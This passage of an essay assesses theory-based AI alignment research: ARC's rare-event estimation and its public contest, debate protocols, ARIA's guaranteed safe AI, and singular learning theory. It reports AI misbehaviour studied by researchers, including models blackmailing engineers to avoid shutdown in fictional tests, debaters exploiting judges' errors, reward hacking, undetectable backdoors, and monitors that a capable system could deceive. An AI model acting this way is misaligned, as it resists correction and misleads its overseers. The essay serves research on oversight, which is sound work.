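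Estimating the risk of a catastrophe requires estimating the probability of a rare event. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability of a rare event. With 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, third-order cumulants gave estimates within about 30 per cent of the true probability for events as rare as roughly one in 570,000.

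These relative errors are more informative than squared errors. As *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, guessing zero for a very rare event gives a tiny squared error. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. Estimating it from a million samples gives an expected squared error of 10⁻¹⁵, while always guessing zero gives 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator could therefore have a squared error a thousand times smaller than sampling's and still be useless for safety. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling in every case will do much better than sampling when the network has structure to exploit, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

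Estimates of this kind can also guide training. A disaster that never appears among the examples has no effect on ordinary training. Developers could instead train a network to reduce a calculated estimate, which could include disasters that have never happened. Wu and colleagues tried this on a harmless task, training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random weights, and the weights stop being random as training goes on.

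### A public contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited others to improve on its methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), it admitted that these methods break down in deeper networks and offered at least $100,000 in prizes. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's review of the published entries, reported that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Another contestant wrote in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that they had spent most of the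 contest on a method that calculated from the weights before finding that plain sampling beat it by a factor of 4.4.

The organisers made the second phase's networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. Wu and colleagues had conjectured that their method's error depends on depth divided by width, raised to the power K. If so, the change would cut the third-order (K = 3) error by a factor of 512. The new networks also had the same depth-to-width ratio as those in Wu and colleagues' most prominent experiment.

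| Network | Depth ÷ width | How cumulant methods did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 256 wide | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 layers, 256 wide | 1/64 | Roughly 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 layers, 256 wide | 1/32 | Began to lose at fourth order |
| 32 layers, 256 wide (contest, first phase) | 1/8 | Mostly lost to variations on sampling |
| 16 layers, 1,024 wide (contest, second phase) | 1/64 | One third-order entry was around tenth in September |

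*Everything we tried* (504aldo) describes the tenth-placed entry, which came from a one-person team. Changing the networks was a sensible way to get useful algorithms, and ARC had said at the start that it expected to change them. But the change made the second phase a weaker test of ARC's prediction. The prediction would be hard to refute anyway, because it concerns the best possible algorithms, and a contest reveals only the best ones found so far.

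### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks are very different from the systems that worry ARC. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares predicting a trained network's behaviour to a proof by induction. The base case is a network at the start of training, and the inductive step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights. He expects the inductive step to be much harder.

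Methods that use a model's internals had some earlier success with trained language models. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that they beat plain sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. But importance sampling, which draws more often from inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling, did better still.

Even tiny trained networks have proved difficult to understand. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one its researchers studied closely has 432 and finds the second-largest of ten numbers, but they had failed to understand it fully. Hilton wrote that even matching the performance of sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough. ARC has also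 made partial progress on very wide two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble programs so thoroughly that, if two programs have the same size and do the same thing, no efficient algorithm could tell which one a scrambled version came from. (This is weaker than the kind of scrambling that a 2001 paper proved impossible.) If training could hide a network's workings like that, studying the finished weights would not reveal them. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

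David Matolcsi, who spent a little over a year at ARC before becoming sceptical, doubts that anyone knows how to do the recording. An explanation has limited room, so the algorithm that writes it must choose which of the network's many regularities to include. Matolcsi (2025) calls this problem crucial, extremely hard and unsolved in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC's answer at the time was to score explanations by how well they covered what mattered, and let an algorithm improve the score within a fixed budget. The matching sampling principle has since provided a way to tell whether an explanation is good enough, but not a way to write one. To its credit, ARC recommended Matolcsi's criticisms to its own readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025).

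In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the researcher Michael Winer lists further gaps, including that real inputs don't follow a known formula. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so ARC would estimate the pattern of inputs from data and reserve mechanistic reasoning for the model. That seems reasonable, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped people's homework questions to fool them. Winer says the problem of handling real inputs has recently become a set of definite technical problems, which ARC hasn't yet worked on.

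The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, or at least of catastrophe. A program that detects catastrophes is no use if the system it monitors is capable enough to deceive it. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. He also wrote in June 2026 that he couldn't "even begin to articulate" how checking whether an output happened for the right reason would work, which was one of the challenges on which ARC had once expected progress within six months.

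### What would count against the agenda

Winer also wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He said that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

It is useful for a researcher to say this about his own agenda, but it is too vague to serve as a failure condition. Winer doesn't say which toy examples he has in mind, how long failure would have to continue, or what ARC would do about it. A supporter could reach 2030 without a good example and still say it was too early to worry. Winer was also giving his own view rather than ARC's.

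The matching sampling principle is hard to refute for a different reason. If an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC can reply that its explanation of the network was incomplete. And until somebody defines "mechanistic", people can disagree about whether a successful estimator is mechanistic.

ARC tried to fix this with a stronger conjecture that could be stated without the word "mechanistic". The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. If so, researchers could have searched for any estimator with a finite total and hoped that it would turn out to be mechanistic. That search would have had a purely formal goal, which AI systems could work on.

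Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the conjecture just as they were about to publish six months of work. They checked the counterexample in Lean, a proof checker. Strictly, it refutes a version of the conjecture that counts how often an algorithm consults a random function, rather than its computing time, but they think the main version is very likely false too. They had already found estimators with a finite total for several particular problems, but quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which aren't mechanistic, often have one as well.

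ARC gave up this line of research but lowered its confidence in the matching sampling principle only slightly. This fits the pattern Lakatos described, in which researchers protect a central idea and give up something less important. It seems justified here, because the counterexample shows only that an estimator can't always beat sampling, and the original principle requires only that it match sampling. But ARC has lost its best prospect of a simple formal test for the principle.

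Hilton and colleagues spent about a person-year on the failed conjecture, and they call this a strategic mistake even given what they knew beforehand. They think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling such a problem. Since then, they have put more effort into concepts, writing and infrastructure, so that they can use stronger AI systems when these arrive.

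For a funder, the 432-parameter model would make a better failure condition than Winer's red flag. Anyone can download it and compare an estimator's error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. People would still have to judge whether the estimator was mechanistic, but they could agree on a deadline and on how much effort to make. AI systems can now try far more ideas than a handful of researchers could in 2022, so their also failing to match sampling on a model this small would be considerable evidence against the agenda.

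## Debate, guaranteed safe AI and singular learning theory

ARC had to devise its own benchmark, but researchers on three other alignment agendas started from existing theory. Debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Guaranteed safe AI extends formal verification to AI systems and their surroundings, and singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study what neural networks learn. The borrowed theorems are sound, as Thom's was, but in each case researchers still have to show that the mathematics fits the new subject.

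### Two debaters and a weak judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. A person who cannot assess a long piece of AI work may still be able to settle one small point in it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system makes a large change to a program and another reviews it for mistakes. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one step, and they end up arguing about which version of a library is installed. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

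Complexity theory shows that, in ideal conditions, debate can let a judge settle disputes about computations far too long to check directly. Suppose Alice says that a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps ends in "yes", and Bob disagrees. Alice writes down what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her answer is wrong, at least one half of her account contains an error, so Bob picks that half and Alice writes down the memory at its midpoint. They repeat this, and after 1,000 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge checks.

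Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that an efficient judge can use debate to settle exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems using an amount of memory small enough for the judge to read, though the number of steps can be astronomical. Judges who can only check a written proof are thought to be able to settle far fewer problems.

The theorem still holds if some of the steps involve asking a person for an opinion, whatever that person's opinions are. Complexity theorists call such a result relativizing. A 1992 theorem shows that a judge who questions a single untrusted machine can settle the same class of problems, but that theorem doesn't relativize, so it can't be applied directly to work that depends on human judgement.

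The 2018 paper also had a toy demonstration in which the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The theorem assumes that the debaters can solve any problem. Real AI systems can't, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could take advantage of this. Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into many ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't find out which without factoring the number, and RSA is secure only because nobody can do that. Alice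 doesn't know where the flaw is either. If Bob challenges a range at random, he will probably choose a true claim and lose. Barnes called this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments had already come up in experiments.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published doubly efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, even though the judge looks at very few of them. In the software example, the author would have to document every part of the program thoroughly enough to answer each plausible objection in advance. This prevents obfuscation, but the debaters can no longer skip the parts that nobody disputes.

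In prover–estimator debate, the 2025 method, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains only if she gets the direction right, and her gain is proportional to Bob's error. Suppose one of ten claims is false, nobody knows which, and Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's error is only 10 percentage points, and if she hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to one point. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither she nor Bob can find.

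However, Bob can beat a correct but fragile argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that can survive small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of probability at most ε in each part change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn it, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, one error is enough, and ρ is 50.

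The main theorem was wrong when it first appeared, because the original definition of stability didn't support it. Three academics, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error, corrected the definition and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026. Their correction is better evidence of outside scrutiny than a favourable review would have been, because they had to understand the proof to repair it.

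In October some of the same people published a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins him the debate, or challenges one of its parts. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support her and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. With five levels of argument like this, he follows false claims all the way down in about one debate in 1,000. Checking every branch would take nearly 10 billion debates. Honesty is also now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers each individual question, whereas prover–estimator debate offers one only on average.

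Li and colleagues also proved that a method can't find the flaw with substantially fewer queries than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers. Like the converse of Shannon's theorem, this rules out a whole class of improvements, so anyone who wants a better method must assume something about how people judge.

### Doubts about the debaters and the judge

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able AI systems, one of which must argue for the truth. Supporters reply that training rewards each debater for exposing the other's lies. This works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) acknowledged was uncertain.

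Chen and colleagues showed that a judge sometimes needs only one untrusted system, if a small fraction of wrong answers wouldn't change the conclusion. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduced the checking required by saving a copy of the AI system's state and restoring it before each question, so that the system can't adjust one answer to fit another. In a test based on handwritten digits, the judge needed about 76 queries to check calculations that used up to 67 million. The test measured how much checking was needed and didn't involve a deceptive model. The method also fails if the system can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

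Early tests of whether debate helps real judges were encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues gave debaters a story that the judge couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48 to 76 per cent and of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. But the debaters' advantage was access to the text, and debate showed no consistent benefit in later experiments without hidden text.

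In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who knew less than the debaters, without hiding any text from them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

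| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People | Debate, then a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The human judges improved after a debate but not after talking to the adviser, as supporters of debate would hope. However, they were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time. With roughly a hundred people in each experiment, 58 per cent accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing.

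The results for AI judges matter because developers who trained a model on millions of debates couldn't use people to judge them all. Debate helped one model, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with it, though the drop could be chance. When groups of similar models discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite was true in mixed groups.

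The best evidence from training dates from 2026. Carro and colleagues credit Zachary Kenton and colleagues with the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with ordinary training on another AI system's feedback. In a different experiment that year, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

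Predictable mistakes by the judge, whether a person or a model, are probably the most serious problem for the theory of debate, which assumes that the judge answers simple questions correctly. A debater can learn to steer arguments towards these mistakes. Requiring stable arguments helps with scattered errors, but not with a prejudice that affects most of the evidence in the same way. Some researchers suggest juries of varied judges, and the weighted vote in Carro and colleagues' experiment offers some early support for this.

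### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI system controls the frequency of an electricity grid and halves any deviation from the correct frequency every second. According to the world model, outside disturbances add at most 0.1 hertz in that time. If the deviation is 0.2 hertz or less now, it will be at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 hertz a second later, so it will never exceed 0.2 hertz. Proofs about program loops use invariants in the same way. But if a power station fails and adds 0.5 hertz, the proof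 no longer applies.

When the controller is a neural network, researchers may be unable to find a safety argument by hand. They can instead train a second network to act as a certificate, a function whose existence implies that the controller is safe. Training the second network may be difficult, but a small, trusted program can check the result.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, adopted a version of this idea. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme was supposed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Success would then help persuade the world to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its proposals.

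Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, rewrote its plan in May 2026. According to Ammann's version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled its own machine-learning work because AI had advanced faster than expected, and moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that international agreement on gatekeepers was now less likely to come in time. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

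The tools include mathematical languages for systems that mix software with physical processes and chance, and a kind of database in which many AI agents can work on proofs at once. Other teams are looking for ways to help people examine specifications and fair ways to decide how much risk a specification should allow. ARIA had allocated all the money for tools by May 2026 but still had some left for applications. The new plan describes products the programme intends to deliver, such as an open-source toolkit, but no finished ones.

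As evidence that the approach can work, Ammann cites an earlier American military programme. In that programme, verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This shows that verification can keep attackers out of real machines, but none of the software was a capable AI system, so whether anyone can verify the behaviour of such a system remains an open question.

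Many critics doubt that anyone can write the world model or the specification for an AI system that talks to millions of people. The definitions needed to state one theorem about a small kernel run to thousands of lines, and there is no accepted mathematical model of how advice affects a person's life. Supporters can reply that good models exist for power grids, supply chains and some medical devices. They also suggest bounding the probability of harm, and monitoring the system so that a simpler backup controller can take over when observations stop fitting the model. This reply is convincing for a grid but doesn't help much with a general-purpose assistant, where the worry about powerful AI is greatest.

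ARIA's new direction is sensible, given how much easier AI agents have made it to produce proofs, but it has moved the programme some distance from the original proposal. Verified code is safer to use whoever wrote it, but the proof doesn't cover the AI system that wrote the code. The programme could therefore succeed in cybersecurity without testing the gatekeeper idea. It will also be hard to judge the programme a failure, because Ammann plans to keep revising what counts as an ambitious target as AI improves. A funder in a fast-moving field has good reasons to revise its targets, but doing so makes early promises less useful as evidence.

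### What the shape of the loss might reveal

Developers train a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it does on the training examples. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights, with low-loss settings at the bottom of valleys. Many settings give the same low loss but may behave differently on new inputs. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how much room there is at the bottom of each valley, meaning how far the weights can vary while the loss stays low.

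Suppose a network has only one weight, w. If the loss is w², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, they lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general, the volume of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like

volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The number λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, and a smaller λ means a roomier valley. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller value, because many changes to their weights make little or no difference to what they do.

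Watanabe proved that λ affects what an ideal Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner keeps every setting of the weights in play and gives more probability to those that fit the data. After n examples, it favours the valley with the lowest value of approximately

n × average loss + λ × log n

In an example with invented numbers, one valley has an average loss of 0.010 and a λ of 50, and a second has a loss of 0.012 and a λ of 10. After 1,000 examples the first scores about 355 and the second about 81, so the learner settles in the second, which is simpler but less accurate. After a million examples the scores are about 10,691 and 12,138, so it moves to the first. The switch comes at about 250,000 examples. The theory therefore predicts that a learner can change its solution quite suddenly as data accumulates.

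Researchers can estimate λ near a trained network's weights by nudging the weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises. In 2023 a team including the mathematician Daniel Murfet studied a tiny network that had to represent several features in only two dimensions. Its solutions placed the features at the corners of regular polygons, and during training it jumped from simple, inaccurate arrangements to more complex, accurate ones. This roughly matched the theory, even though ordinary training isn't Bayesian.

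Jesse Hoogland and colleagues then measured the learning coefficient of a language model with about three million parameters throughout its training, and divided the training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off. The stages matched recognisable changes in the model, which learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The researchers had identified these stages from the coefficient without using any information about the skills. But recognising a stage is easier than predicting one, and none of these skills involved honesty or hidden goals.

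Alignment researchers mainly worry about how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. When asked online whether any theorems in the field covered such cases, Hoogland agreed that existing work was about new examples of the same kind as the training data. Supporters also hypothesise, according to a University of Sydney seminar announcement, that the geometry of the loss reflects the structure of the computation inside the network, so that a learner could favour one algorithm over another even when both fit the data. If so, measuring the geometry might show which algorithm the network had learned. The hypothesis is reasonable to investigate, but the theorem about λ doesn't imply it.

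### A theorem from 1964, checked by machine

Calculating λ exactly is hard when the bottom of a valley is a set of crossing curves or sharp points, which mathematicians call singularities. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates can always untangle them. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives the version learning theorists use. In suitable coordinates, both the function and the factor by which the change of coordinates scales volumes become simple products of powers.

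The method is easiest to see on a loss with no real tangle, x² + y². Substituting x = u and y = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|. If the loss contains u to the power k and the area factor contains |u| to the power h, then λ is (h + 1)/k, which here is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This is correct because the points with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, which is proportional to ε to the power 1. In harder cases, λ is the smallest such fraction among the coordinates.

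In October 2026 Resolution, a new alignment organisation, announced that AI agents had written a machine-checked version of Hironaka's theorem in Lean. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that the work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in AI use and produced about 600,000 lines. A researcher and some agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. Another agent then assigned some agents to do the mathematics, some to write Lean and others to check progress.

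Nobody in learning theory seriously doubted Hironaka's theorem, so the formal proof hardly changes how much anyone should trust singular learning theory. The proof's value is practical, and Resolution says its agents have already used the new library to extend parts of the theory. Large formal proofs were also becoming common. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude finished formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, using about 14 million lines of Lean.

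A result's importance to mathematics is a poor guide to its importance for alignment here. In *Resolutions*, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) released about 4.5 million lines of Lean code on 6 December. The code, which came from an anonymous sender, proves resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic. Those settings include number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Mathematicians had wanted such a proof for decades, but a network's loss is a function of real numbers, a case Hironaka's theorem already covered.

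Researchers have to measure whether a large model's learning coefficient is related to its honesty, because a proof in Lean can't establish that. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether such measurements during training can predict sudden changes in capability or honesty. Even if they can, that would be only part of a solution. Resolution expects the theory to show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for, and hopes that debate or similar methods can supply that.

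### Who pays for the theory

The institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a fund for all kinds of alignment research, including theory. The fund first gave its size as over £15 million, with backing from governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropists. Resolution's founders, some of whom came from that team, later put the figure at £30 million. The fund supported Chen, Kalai and Xi's work on replacing debate with a single AI system.

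For each field, the research agenda explains a problem and why it matters for alignment, then lists questions to answer. It separates established questions from those on which the team knew of no earlier work. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* calls for both working protocols and impossibility results, because knowing what can't be done helps researchers choose what to try. One problem concerns backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In 2022, cryptographers showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient test could detect, but only in networks with a special mathematical structure. One of the agenda's questions is whether that structure is necessary, and either answer would help people who design tests.

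These statements describe the results the fund wants more than how it compares applicants. But according to Guan and colleagues, the institute's team holds that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes, and a referee could apply that test immediately. The requirement follows from the need to include human judgement, and it excludes some of the most celebrated theorems in the subject. A referee can therefore reject impressive but unsuitable mathematics without waiting for a practical application. It would have been hard to reject catastrophe theory's social models this way by looking at Thom's theorem alone.

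Much larger sums followed. Resolution brought together people from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an organisation working on singular learning theory, with Irving in overall charge of research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant more than forty times as large as the one MIRI received from the same funder in 2017. Resolution's hiring and computing needs determine whether it receives $52 million of the total. These conditions are reasonable for an organisation that has to grow, but neither depends on whether the theories work.

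Resolution says that any of its research directions could fail, and that it would publicise evidence that alignment is hard. It also argues that people working on different theories will make faster progress together. That may be true, but bringing them together puts much of the field's theoretical work under one organisation that initially had one funder, whereas the Hindsight report recommended several. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of its grant to others, and new groups are forming. RESI, an institute led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, wants to find precise definitions of safety and mechanisms that provably meet them.

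The table gives the position of the three agendas in early December 2026.

| | Debate | Guaranteed safe AI | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise problem | Yes, if the judge's answers to simple questions are taken as correct | Yes for software and some machines, but not for general-purpose AI | Yes for Bayesian learning, but not for honesty or hidden goals |
| Proved result | Debate can settle any problem in PSPACE; later protocols handle obfuscation for stable arguments | Proofs about kernels and simple controllers, mostly from older research | The learning coefficient governs which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers |
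| Toy demonstration | Handwritten digits, then question-answering with mixed results | Verified software on real vehicles, but no gatekeeper for a powerful AI system | Stages of learning in tiny networks and a small language model |
| Outside checking | Academics found and repaired an error in a main theorem; independent tests with human and AI judges | Attackers tested the older verified software | Lean checked a theorem that the theory relies on, but not its relevance to alignment |
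| Failure condition | Single protocols can fail, as the first did; none agreed for the whole agenda | Targets that ARIA expects to revise | None agreed, though learning coefficients that failed to predict changes in honesty would count against it |

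## Differences between alignment and the historical cases

In 1976 cryptographers agreed on what would count as breaking a public-key system, although nobody had yet built a complete one. The alignment research agendas of debate, guaranteed safe AI and singular learning theory have more theorems than public-key cryptography had then, but there is no agreed test for a whole agenda. Critics of theory-first alignment research cite this and several other differences, and conclude that the successes of older theories are a poor guide to whether it will succeed.

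### Defining success

Nobody has defined an aligned AI system as precisely as Diffie and Hellman defined a broken cipher. An aligned system should do what people intend, but people often don't know exactly what they intend, and they disagree with each other. A theorist who proves something about "aligned" systems may therefore have used the wrong definition.

Supporters reply that the purpose of theory is to find the definition. People had used telegraphs and telephones for a century before Shannon worked out how to measure what they were sending. Cryptographers needed more than one attempt to define security. In Hellman's example of RSA, the message 2 always becomes 18, so an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is 2 can encrypt 2 herself and compare. In 1982, six years after public-key cryptography was introduced, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter definition,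 under which seeing the encrypted message must not help an eavesdropper work out anything about the original except its length.

That reply is good up to a point. Cryptographers all agreed that an eavesdropper who had confirmed her guess had won, so they could test the new definition against a clear case. Alignment researchers also have some clear cases, such as a model that blackmails an engineer. But a full definition of alignment must also settle cases that people disagree about, such as when an AI system should refuse its user's instructions. A narrower target, such as the definition of catastrophe that ARC needs, would avoid some of these disputes.

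### Systems that don't exist yet

Bell Labs could measure the noise on real telephone lines, but alignment theorists cannot yet study the AI systems that worry them most, because those systems would be more capable than any that exist. Some of them compare their task to curing a disease that nobody has caught. Alignment researchers may also get only one attempt, because a sufficiently capable AI system might prevent people from replacing it, whereas users of a broken cipher can switch to another.

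Alignment theorists have no exact description of what the future machines they are planning for could do. Quantum mechanics gave such a description to the entrants in NIST's competition, who proposed ciphers to resist large quantum computers, which nobody has built, and to the theorists who proved the threshold theorem decades before any hardware could use it. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would resemble an ideal reasoner, and this was one of the main things its reviewers doubted.

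Today's models arguably provide a partial test of alignment theory. *More Is Different for AI* contrasts an "Engineering" approach to safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a "Philosophy" approach, which considers the limit of very advanced systems. The Engineering approach has become more informative as models have improved. For example, in fictional dilemmas that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

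Theorists can take some credit for that example. They had long argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the blackmail had a different cause. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. In an unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters, probably from science fiction. In one test it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The theorists had therefore predicted the behaviour without identifying its cause, which Anthropic needed to know to find a good remedy.

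Success with current models also doesn't show that alignment methods will keep working. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. The tests may also become less reliable. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who rely on reading that reasoning will therefore miss more of what such models do.

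### Whether theory has a grip on neural networks

A cryptographer can choose a cipher simple enough to prove things about, but nobody chooses the detailed workings of a trained network. Sceptics of theory-first research point to computer vision, which many researchers in the 1980s treated as applied mathematics, working on geometry, probability and optimisation. In the 2010s, neural networks trained on huge collections of images overtook their methods, although nobody could fully explain why the networks worked so well.

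Even Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who argue for theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They are optimistic because researchers know the rule by which the weights change and can record every weight at every step of training. Economists lack comparable information about bidders. Training is still hard to analyse because millions or billions of weights affect each other, but physicists have often found simple laws for systems with many interacting parts.

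Simon and colleagues point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can describe exactly, and to regular relationships between a model's size and its performance. Engineers already use theory to tune settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one, which saves expensive trial runs. Different networks also tend to learn similar internal representations, at least by some measures. If that holds up, researchers wouldn't have to develop a new theory for every new model.

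This is decent evidence that a useful theory of neural networks is possible, but it may not be the theory that alignment needs. Simon and colleagues mainly want to predict averages, such as a model's overall error, and prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to worst-case guarantees. A model with an excellent average score can still behave disastrously in one rare situation. They also describe their approach as the furthest from the study of a model's personality and goals.

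Engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics, and aeroplanes flew before anyone had a mature theory of flight. These examples suggest that theory can come later and improve a technology that already works. They offer little comfort to someone who expects the first serious AI failure to be irreversible, because the early engineers learned a great deal from boilers that exploded and aeroplanes that crashed.

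### The case for starting with experiments

Researchers who think theory is useful can still favour experiments. They can argue that fixing failures in existing models helps people now, gives quick feedback, and shows theorists what needs explaining. Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude is a good example.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios much like the test, using only examples in which the AI behaved well. This barely helped. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked far better. The researchers then tried a quite different kind of training data, conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three fictional dilemmas. Amounts are in tokens (words or parts of words).

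| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
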